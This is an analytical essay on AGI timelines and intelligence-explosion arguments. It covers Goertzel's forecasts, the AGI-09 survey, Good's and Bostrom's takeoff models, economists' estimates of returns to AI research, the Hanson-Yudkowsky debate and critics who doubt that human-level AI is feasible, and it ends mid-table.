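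Goertzel thought his design could produce human-level AGI in three to ten years with adequate funding. He once said that the work would not be much less worthwhile to him if it took five times as long, but that if it took ten times as long he would consider other routes, such as brain scanning. By that standard, he could wait 15 to 50 years without giving up on the design. That is reasonable for a researcher choosing a career, but of little use to anyone planning around the date.

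### The AGI-09 survey

In March 2009 Goertzel, his father, Ted Goertzel, and Seth Baum surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for AGI researchers. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes the group as eleven academics, six of them PhD students, plus researchers from companies and independent organisations, a non-profit administrator and a patent attorney. All but four were actively doing AI research.

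The main question was when an AI would pass a Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median answers were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The survey didn't specify how long the test would last, but the organisers told those who asked to think of an hour's conversation, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute test with tricks.

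Respondents in 2009 disagreed about which abilities would come first. One thought a machine might find Nobel-quality science easier than the Turing test, since it would not have to fake human quirks. Another expected that better language processing might let an AI pass a primary school exam without having a child's intelligence, which is a good description of why test scores can mislead.

The answers about funding fit poorly with Goertzel's argument. Respondents moved their dates by only a few years when they imagined $100 billion of funding, though some forms had $1 billion because of a typing error, so not everyone answered the same question. Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and some feared that huge sums would draw researchers into administration or suppress dissenting views. Several preferred modest grants to many groups following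 different approaches. On design, though, most agreed with Goertzel that combining several approaches was more promising than relying on one.

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) concludes that people should take seriously the possibility of human-level AI in the near term. The survey supports that modest conclusion, because it shows that some informed people held the view and could give reasons for it. It can't show what AI researchers in general believed. People who attend a conference on AGI are likely to think AGI is achievable. At a more academic gathering in 2006, 41% of those polled said that computers would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years. Even if the 21 respondents had been a random sample of a larger group, that group's median could plausibly have fallen anywhere between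 the sixth and sixteenth of their ranked answers.

### Goertzel's later dates

From 2015 onwards, Goertzel mostly gave dates without the condition about effort.

| When he said it | What he said | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Ten years, if people really tried | 2016 |
| 2015 | One to two decades | 2025 to 2035 |
| March 2024 | Three to eight years, most likely 2029 or 2030 | 2027 to 2032 |
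| January 2026 | Possible in 2026, best guess 2027 or 2028 | 2027 to 2028 |
| First half of 2026, to Shapira | 2029, give or take a few years | 2027 to 2032 |
| About May 2026 | 12 to 18 months, or "easily" 36 to 48 | 2027 to 2030 |

Goertzel (2015) made the 2015 forecast in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, and contrasted it with the three to four decades that surveyed experts expected. The forecast has held up much better than the ten-year target. Its midpoint was 2030, and his estimates since then have stayed near that year. The small shifts within 2026 are harder to interpret. The earliest dates appear in an essay meant to recruit staff and investors for his new organisation, OpenBGI, and he gives no calculation for them.

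His standard for AGI varies too. In Koetsier's *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, he applies that range to a machine as intelligent as "a really smart human on their best day", a much higher standard than matching what people can typically do. He has not lowered his standard to fit recent systems. In 2025 he praised OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro but denied that it was AGI, according to TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI*. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, pointed out that Huang had not specified a definition or test.

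Goertzel explained his reasoning most fully in a talk in Panama in March 2024. He offered three arguments: Kurzweil's long-run exponential trend in computing, the recent progress of language models, and his own work on Hyperon. Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* reported his range of three to eight years, and Al-Sibai's *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts* reported the most likely dates.

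*Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024), a sceptical response to the talk, treats the first two arguments as one and rejects it because technologies often stop improving, as airliners did when their speed levelled off fifty years ago. The general point is right, but it doesn't show when AI will slow down, and AI has improved a great deal since 2024. The response calls Hyperon more interesting but objects that nobody knows whether linking many narrow systems would produce general intelligence or just many narrow systems running in parallel. Goertzel would answer that the systems share a memory, which lets them cooperate. This explains how the design could avoid the problem, but it would take a working system to show that it does.

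### The money went to neural networks

Very large funding eventually came, but companies spent most of it on scaled neural networks rather than on designs like Goertzel's. When Shapira raised the missed ten-year date, Goertzel replied that our species wasn't really trying then and now is. Later progress supports his point about effort. Money and talent have sped up that progress enormously, and the AGI-09 respondents were probably wrong to expect so little from them, since a few theorists on a small budget could not have trained GPT-4. But Goertzel wanted the effort to go into an integrated architecture, and the neural networks that companies built instead can do far more than anything OpenCog has demonstrated.

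Goertzel's best reply is that commercial AI has become more integrated than its makers' talk of scaling suggests. He points to about 600,000 lines of software that leaked from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and to mathematical systems that pair a language model with a program for checking proofs. The gains from agent software support him, but a large neural network still does most of the reasoning in these products. Goertzel wants a separate main system that consults the language model as a "knowledge oracle", and nobody has shown that this works better. One reader of his OpenBGI essay commented that Claude Code already reasons in explicit steps by writing and running programs, much as people work things out on paper, so it may not need a built-in reasoning engine.

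Goertzel also argues that the gains from scaling are running out. In the essay he says that ten times the training compute now brings only about a twofold improvement on benchmarks, but he names no benchmarks and cites no data. Scaling laws already predict modest gains, so modest gains alone wouldn't show that anything had changed. Astra's FrontierMath score also makes a plateau hard to believe.

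His claim that language models lack real creativity has also held up badly. In *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, Goertzel (2026) expected AI to contribute to famous unsolved problems that year, perhaps even the million-dollar Clay prize problems. OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay problems, confirmed this prediction in September, but it came from the kind of company he had said was not trying to solve creativity.

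Goertzel doesn't think a lack of creativity would keep language models out of most workplaces. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, he guessed that they could take over something like 95% of human jobs without being AGI, so his doubts about them are no reason to expect a small effect on work. Models that did take over that many jobs would meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

Goertzel's argument about memory is stronger. He regards the notes and databases that companies attach to their trained models as workarounds for the models' inability to keep learning, and Astra's failure to build on its own inventions fits that view. He intends Hyperon to do better, and his team has already built an agent, OmegaClaw, that combines a language model with Hyperon's long-term memory and symbolic reasoning. The OpenBGI essay mentions "a string of breakthroughs" with OmegaClaw but gives no test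 scores. A fair test would compare the same language model with and without the Hyperon parts, on tasks that take weeks and require it to remember what it has learned. This would cost far less than the $25 million he asked for in 2010.

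## Arguments that machines would pass the human level quickly

Bostrom's hardware estimates and Goertzel's designs concern how machines might reach the human level. The claim that machines would soon be far above it needs a separate argument, which is nearly as old as the computer. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012) quotes this in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, along with a 1959 passage in which the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined putting a well-designed machine to work on designing a better one.

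### Good's argument and its missing step

Good (1965) gave the argument its usual form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, including better versions of itself. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

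The premises don't quite support that conclusion, because each new machine might be better by a smaller amount. If the first successor were 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on forever, no machine would ever be more than about 21% better than the original. An explosion also requires that a given increase in a designer's intelligence produce an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The philosopher David Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis.

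Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares an intelligence explosion to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. With a factor below one, the reaction would have died away. The growth rate also depended on the time per cycle. A small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay, and without that delay the same factor would have doubled the level every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky offered the comparison as a simple starting point, not as evidence about AI.

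### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote the rate of improvement as a fraction:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is optimization power (the skilled design effort going into improving it), and R is recalcitrance, or its resistance to improvement. The speed of a takeoff depends on how O and R change as I rises. The table shows a system that starts at the human level, set at 100, and at first gains 10 points a month.

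| Effort | Resistance | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 160 | 220 | 340 |
| Proportional to intelligence | Constant | 182 | 332 | 1,102 |
| Proportional to intelligence | Proportional to intelligence | 160 | 220 | 340 |
| Proportional to intelligence | Proportional to its square | 148 | 184 | 241 |
| Proportional to intelligence | Falls in inverse proportion | 250 | Infinite at 10 months | |

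If the effort put into improving a system is constant, as when a fixed team of people does all the work, the system improves at a constant rate. If the system does the work itself, its effort grows with its intelligence, and it improves exponentially. But further improvements may also become harder to make, which can cancel or outweigh this advantage.

In his own worked example, Bostrom supposes that constant human effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months. Resistance is therefore falling, because the same effort produces ever larger gains. Once the system contributes as much effort as the people do, the next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and capability rises a thousandfold within 18 months.

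He meant this as an illustration, but it rests on the doubtful assumption that progress in computing came from constant effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that by 2014, keeping chips improving at the usual rate took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If effort has to double whenever capability does, resistance is constant, and the feedback produces exponential growth rather than growth that reaches infinity in a finite time.

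The equation also doesn't specify a unit for intelligence, and the choice of unit can change the shape of the curve. In Moravec's chess example, the number of move sequences that programs examined could grow explosively while their ratings rose steadily.

### The economists' version

Economists have a similar equation for research, and it has the advantage that they can estimate its terms from data:

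g = θ L^λ A^(−β)

A is the quality of AI software, which researchers often measure by how little computation it needs to reach a given performance. The growth rate of A is g, L is the amount of research labour, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if λ is below 1, the rate less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

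Suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Replacing L with A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, an increase of about 7%. With the values reversed, each doubling reduces the growth rate by about 7%. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, take 7.5 years in the accelerating case and 14 years in the fading one. In the accelerating case the doublings keep getting shorter, and infinitely many of them fit into 15 years. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which analyses a model of this kind, notes that the model's originators read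 the infinity as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction.

So progress could be quite slow just above the threshold for an "explosion" and still be fast just below it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. If labour rose a thousandfold and λ were 0.5, research would immediately go about 32 times as fast. Even with β at 0.6, the software would have to improve a thousandfold five times over before progress slowed to its original pace.

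The same can be true of technology in general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the whole economy, far below the threshold. But if the effective number of researchers grew fivefold a year for a decade, technology would still advance by more than 300 years' worth of progress at the ordinary rate. The feedback doesn't have to sustain itself if something else, such as the construction of data centres, keeps increasing the effective number of researchers.

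### Advantages that need no self-improvement

Bostrom also listed reasons why a machine with human-level abilities might quickly do more than a person, even if it never improved its own design. One is speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor completes about two billion cycles. The ratio of ten million greatly overstates any difference in thinking speed, because a large model needs a huge number of calculations to produce one word. But a model that worked only ten times as fast as a person could do a 40-hour week's thinking in four hours, though it would still have to wait three days for the results of a three-day experiment.

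Copying may matter more, because each human specialist needs decades of upbringing and training, while a company that has trained one expert AI model can run as many copies as its computers allow. It can also pass on what one copy learns to all the others by updating the model they share. Today's systems have only part of this advantage, because they do most of their learning before release and identical copies tend to make the same mistakes.

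A company can also buy more hardware. Twice as much money buys roughly twice as many computers, at least until demand pushes up the price or chip factories run out of capacity. Bostrom thought there might be a "hardware overhang", in which enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies already exists when somebody discovers the right software. He expected something similar with knowledge, because a system that had just learned to read as well as a ten-year-old, but at machine speed, might master the Library of Congress within weeks.

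Members of an online reading group on the book objected that developers would exploit such easy gains before their systems reached the human level. In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, one member asks why a machine that could read so fast would not already have read most of the internet while learning how. Events have supported the objection, since language models had been trained on much of the internet long before they could reason well, and developers were already spending heavily on computers. The advantage of copying could still arrive rather suddenly when the systems become dependable, because thousands of copies of an unreliable researcher are of limited use.

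### Hanson's case for broad growth

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has made the most developed case against a sudden takeoff by a single project. He debated Yudkowsky on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" was their word for one AI improving itself so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world.

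Hanson's best example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team lost most of its funding within a few years and dispersed, even though it had seemed a perfect setting for runaway improvement. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He pointed out that many improvements in an economy speed up other improvements, yet their combined effect is normally steady exponential growth. In his view, only the arrival of humans, farming and industry had changed the growth rate dramatically, and the innovators' lead over everyone else was smaller each time as information spread more easily.

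Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had never improved Engelbart's brain. People invented writing, science and computers with much the same brains, whereas an AI could redesign itself. He also argued from evolution that intelligence had not become drastically harder to improve on the way to the human level. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the one from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He saw no reason for progress to stop naturally at the human level, and human thinking had many visible flaws to correct.

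This is a good reason to think that better minds are possible. Hanson replied that we can learn little from it about how easy they are to find. He could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Selection for intelligence may also have become much stronger over those periods, which would weaken the evolutionary evidence.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than their debate's reputation suggests. Hanson had predicted that machine intelligence would cut the time the world economy takes to double from a couple of decades to between a month and a year. Yudkowsky said that a takeoff lasting two years would support his argument as well as one lasting a week. They disagreed mainly about whether one project could pull far ahead of everyone else.

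The record so far favours Hanson on that question. AI has come from large companies that employ thousands of people, buy enormous amounts of computing power and quickly copy one another's methods, whereas Yudkowsky had pictured a small team with a few deep insights. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available models were about four months behind the best closed ones. But Yudkowsky was right that a general ability to learn would matter more than stored facts, while Hanson had praised the hand-built database Cyc in a post titled "I Heart Cyc". No AI has yet taken over all of its own development, so the central claim about feedback remains untested.

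### Prediction and the need for data

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, tried to show that resistance would be high by examining one essential ability, prediction. He models a predictor that starts with beliefs about which hypotheses are likely and revises them by the rules of probability as data arrives. It can then improve in four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, but not better than perfectly.
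- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start with better prior beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without data.
- It can obtain better data, which usually means interacting with the world.

Benthall concludes that an AI can't improve its predictions very far just by rewriting its own code. He adds that if resistance rises in proportion to intelligence, a system that works on itself will improve only at a constant rate, as in the third row of the table above. He also says, wrongly, that Bostrom never considers rising resistance. Bostrom writes that developers often make the easiest improvements first and that resistance may increase as a result.

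The argument rules out unlimited improvement by pure thought, but it doesn't show how far today's systems are from the limits. A limit far above the human level would leave plenty of room for a takeoff, and linear improvement can also be fast. Benthall grants that his argument is not decisive against an intelligence explosion.

The shortage of data matters more in some fields than in others. In mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduces the need for outside data. Much AI research has the same advantage, because a system can change a training method, run it and measure the result. Chan and colleagues think progress in biology might rely more on slow and costly feedback from the real world. An AI might therefore become superhuman at AI research well before it became superhuman at medicine, which would be a narrower takeoff than Good had in mind.

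### Harder ideas and scarce computing power

The growth equation already allows for ideas getting harder to find, through β, but it leaves out the computers that researchers need for experiments. A restaurant with one oven can't serve a hundred times as many meals by hiring a hundred times as many cooks. Similarly, an AI company that created a million AI researchers overnight would still have the same number of chips, and it would need some of them to run the new researchers.

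Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that whether an explosion occurs depends on how well research labour can replace computing power. If it is a good substitute, an explosion still depends on whether λ exceeds β. If it is a poor one, the supply of chips limits progress, and an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI.

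Between those cases, the test becomes whether λ multiplied by labour's share of the research exceeds β. If that share is one third, the earlier example of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 fails, since 0.2 is less than 0.5. With the same share and λ at 0.5, the thousandfold workforce would speed up research about threefold instead of 32-fold.

Defenders of the explosion argument reply that better researchers would need fewer experiments, or could learn more from small ones, as developers already do with scaling laws. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Based on the limited data available, software progress alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do.

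Tasks that AI can't do create a similar bottleneck. Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, models how the speed of research depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks slow the research. In the strictest case, where tasks must be done one after another, automating 90% of the work makes it at most ten times as fast, even if the AI takes no time. Automating 99% raises the limit to a hundred times. A tenfold acceleration would still be extraordinary, so this objection is more about how far a takeoff could go than whether it could start.

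The time needed for each trip round the feedback loop may be the firmest limit on how fast progress can accelerate. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless the length of each trip rapidly approaches zero. Large training runs can take three months or more. Developers can shorten the loop by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but probably not indefinitely. Ord also identifies kinds of growth that are faster than exponential but never become infinite, so a very rapid takeoff is possible even with this limit.

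### Estimates of the returns to software research

Growth accelerates after full automation if r, which is λ divided by β, is above 1. To estimate r, Ho and Whitfill (2025), writing for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compared growth in the number of published papers with growth in software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty was large, and the plausible values across the three fields lay both above and below 1.

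Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. With their central values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, software would by then be more than 350 times as efficient. But a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which is hard to reconcile with their own warning that researchers duplicate one another's work.

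Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, using OpenAI's record from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models improved threefold. Weighting computing at two thirds of the research input gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. To account for computing power as a bottleneck, they had to divide all their estimates by three, which lowers the range from published papers to between 0.4 and 0.6.

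Both methods have obvious faults. Counting papers on language misses ideas borrowed from other fields, and counting one company's inputs misses the academic research it relies on. Including slower-growing academic work would probably raise the estimates. The efficiency figures are long-run averages, so they can't show whether progress sped up or slowed as the field grew. The model also treats better AI researchers as equivalent to more of them, though any number of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would achieve very little.

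More elaborate models have similar problems with their inputs. One reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* complained that half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five laboratory employees to guess. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds hardware, other research and the money that growth makes available for more research. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce infinite growth within six years. The model partly answers the objection about scarce chips because it lets the chip supply grow, but the timing depends on how the feedback loops are calibrated.

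It seems reasonable to take a large acceleration seriously, but these estimates can't show that it would sustain itself. The dispute over computing power is enough by itself to move the estimate of r from well above the threshold to well below it. Measured speed-ups inside AI laboratories, and Cotra's calculation from them, are a more direct guide. Ho and Whitfill propose going further by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. If those with small budgets did nearly as well, scarce chips would be a much weaker reason to expect a slow takeoff.

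## Arguments that human-level machines are impossible or far off

The preceding sections assume that machines can reach the human level. Some critics think no computer ever could. Others doubt only that present methods will get there, and a third group objects to the question itself because they don't think "general intelligence" refers to anything definite. These claims differ greatly in strength, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

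### Knowledge that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who became an AI consultant to the RAND Corporation in 1964, wrote a report comparing the field to alchemy. RAND's AI leaders thought it was nonsense and didn't want it published, but Fjelland (2020) recounts in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* that it became the most requested report in RAND's history. Dreyfus argued that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but can't state it, so programmers can't write it into a machine. For example, cyclists stay upright by steering through a series of small curves, and for a given lean, doubling the speed requires a curve only a quarter as sharp. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't improve their riding.

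This was a good criticism of expert systems, but neural networks learn from examples without anyone stating the rules. Fjelland grants that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could handle tacit knowledge. But he argues that Go belongs to an idealised world, whereas people learn about the real one through a body, a childhood and a culture.

Fjelland's main example is causation. If A correlates with B, then B also correlates with A, so to find out whether A causes B, somebody has to change A and watch what happens. Google's researchers tracked influenza through search terms that rose and fell with it. By 2013, their model's estimate of doctor visits for flu-like illness was twice the official figure, probably because some of the terms followed winter rather than flu. Fjelland concludes that computers can't answer causal questions, because they can't intervene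 in the world, and that they can't pass the Turing test either.

Later evidence counts against both conclusions. Fjelland's evidence on the Turing test was a chat with Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot, which called his question about shaking hands dumb and couldn't explain why. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program, and they took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a persona. The AGI-09 organisers had warned about tests this short, but the chatbots Fjelland discussed were usually recognisable as programs much sooner. Software agents also intervene routinely. An agent repairing a program changes one line, reruns the test and compares the results, which is the procedure Fjelland recommends for identifying causes.

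The point about bodies is stronger for physical work, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. But engineers can put a learning system in a robot. The point would rule out AGI only if general intelligence required a living body or a human childhood, and that would need a separate argument.

### Systems that mathematics can't capture

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) start from the premise that computers can only run mathematical models. They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, meaning one that keeps evolving, depends on its context and has no fixed set of possible states. They conclude that because mathematics can model such systems only partly and for limited purposes, no program can reproduce what these systems do.

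The argument's main technical claim is that complex systems are not ergodic. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show how these averages can differ. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average across players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player gains 50% about as often as he loses 40%, and so loses about 5% a round overall. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 would have an average of about $13,000, while the typical player would have about 50 cents.

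Similarly, a trained model's error on past data is a reliable guide to its error on future data only if both come from the same distribution, but human life keeps producing situations that were not in the past data.

Landgrebe and Smith also answer the two usual arguments that AGI must be possible. One relies on the mathematical result, which Korinek cites, that a neural network can approximate any function. They reply that this doesn't show that training would find the right network, or that human behaviour is a fixed function. The other argument is that a computer could simulate the brain because the brain is a physical system. They reply that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. Both answers seem right, and they leave the possibility of AGI unproven.

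They don't make it impossible, though. Replying to an earlier version of the argument, Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that Landgrebe and Smith claim a mathematical impossibility without a mathematical proof. Their model is the halting problem, for which Turing proved that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. But Landgrebe and Smith show only that no *known* method can fully model complex systems. Smith would say that the difference hardly matters. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the* (2022) quotes him as saying that success would take a greater revolution in mathematics than the invention of calculus. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

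Rapaport also doubts that AGI needs a full model of anything. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but no human driver is that reliable. People usually manage with only partial knowledge of a complicated world.

A further difficulty for Landgrebe and Smith is that evolution built the human brain without a mathematical model of it. They are materialists, and they hold that the brain copes with new situations without any preparation. So a process can produce something that behaves intelligently without anyone having an adequate theory of how it works, and engineers who train neural networks rely on much the same possibility.

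Their predictions vary in how easy they are to check. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe held that no machine could master human dialogue "in its full generality", a phrase that leaves room to discount any particular success. In *barry smith on artificial intelligence* (2025), Smith predicted that no machine will ever beat people at poker if the players can see each other, which a match could settle. In the 2026 essay, he and Landgrebe expect machines to fail tests made of fresh, secret material because, they say, machines can't cope with sequences of words or symbols that weren't in their training. This was already doubtful when they published it in October. A proof of an unsolved problem can't be in the training data, and OpenAI had disclosed its Navier–Stokes proof the month before. However, mathematics is an orderly domain, and what they have in mind is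 closer to running a shop, which the AI in San Francisco did badly.

### The intractability proof

Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a proof, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, and so that a human-like program could exist, but they claim that nobody can find one by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

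They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and she can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The standard is also very low. If two out of ten possible actions would be human-like in each situation, picking at random succeeds 20% of the time, and her program only has to do slightly better. She doesn't have to produce such a program every time she tries. The program's margin over chance may also shrink as situations become more complicated, but not too fast.

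The proof connects her task to an abstract problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here the examples are strings of ones and zeros, each with a single further bit to predict. Either some small, efficient program predicts that bit perfectly, or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the problem is to tell which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would provide fast methods for thousands of others, and most computer scientists believe that none exist. The proof then runs as follows:

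1. Suppose that some fast learning method solves Dr Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its examples to the method, treating each string as a situation and the extra bit as the behaviour.
3. If a perfect program exists, the method has a fair chance of producing one that beats a coin toss. If not, there is nothing for it to find.
4. Run the method many times, test each result on new examples and keep the best.
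5. If the best one clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that it doesn't.
6. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out. So the fast learning method can't exist.

The time needed to solve an intractable problem can grow exponentially with the problem's size. A machine that checks 10¹⁸ strings a second would need about 40,000 years to check every 100-bit string, and each extra bit would double that time. Van Rooij and her co-authors conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human until somebody tests it rigorously.

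Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the second step. The learning method was supposed to work on human behaviour, but the examples in the proof come from an arbitrary source. A method could learn what people do and still fail on data from a cryptographic scrambling function. The proof is valid only if Dr Ingenia's method has to work on every source of data that a computer could efficiently sample. In that case, it shows that some simple functions can't be learned from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

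Guerzhoy tests the proof by applying it to other tasks. The mathematics doesn't depend on anything specific to people, so the same steps would show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, the collection used to train AlexNet, or even to tell dark images from bright ones.

Defenders could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that human working memory is small, and that the steps people write down would be part of the data and might make learning easy. He also notes that real learning systems have built-in biases toward certain patterns, which can suit them to a particular kind of data. A correct proof would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that no such bias helps. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour *can*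 be learned.

The evidence from language models is also hard to reconcile with the original conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues say existing systems fail even the theorem's low standard. But writing is a large part of human behaviour, and a model that narrows the next word from tens of thousands of options to the equivalent of seven or eight does far better than chance. They add that such systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations. That may be true, but their standard weights situations by how often they occur, so a system can meet it while failing in a vast number of rare ones.

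### What language models may still lack

Many critics expect human-level machines eventually but think language models won't lead to them, or will do so only with a major addition. Most respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence also doubted that scaling would be enough.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company, thinks current AI lacks a world model, a system that predicts the results of possible actions so that a machine can choose the best one. He thinks predicting every detail of a video is hopeless because some details, such as how each leaf will flutter, are unpredictable. His designs instead predict a compressed description of the scene. One of them, V-JEPA 2, was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on only about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then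 guide robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This result is promising, but the system is still far less skilled than a child.

LeCun also has a mathematical argument against models that write one word at a time. If each word has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and a 5,000-word answer has less than a 1% chance. The argument holds only if a model can't recover from a mistake. DeepSeek's model learned during training to go back over its own work, and agents can run a test and try again, so errors don't have to accumulate this way.

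Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well near their training examples and become unreliable further away. He saw support for this in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study by Apple researchers. The study tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. The shortest solution takes 7 moves with three discs and 1,023 with ten. The models did well on small stacks but failed completely on large ones, even when given the procedure. Defenders of the models replied that the largest puzzles needed longer answers than the models could give, and that the models could write a short program to solve them. Few people would make 1,023 moves without a mistake either, but Marcus can fairly answer that we expect a computer to be better at this than a person.

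As a remedy, he proposes combining neural networks with symbolic tools such as programs and logic. Much like Goertzel, he says the success of models that write and run code vindicates his view. But if these systems already count as the hybrid he wanted, the lack of such a hybrid is no longer a reason to expect a long delay.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. By this definition, a program that has played millions of games of chess has great skill but may have very little intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 therefore compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need. The best models scored below 1% at its launch in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% six months later. That score is strong evidence against the claim that such models can't handle novelty, but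 it doesn't fully measure intelligence in Chollet's sense, because outsiders don't know how much a model has practiced on similar games.

| Critic | Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022 | A model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table moves the things on it | Wrong; models could answer such questions by 2023 |
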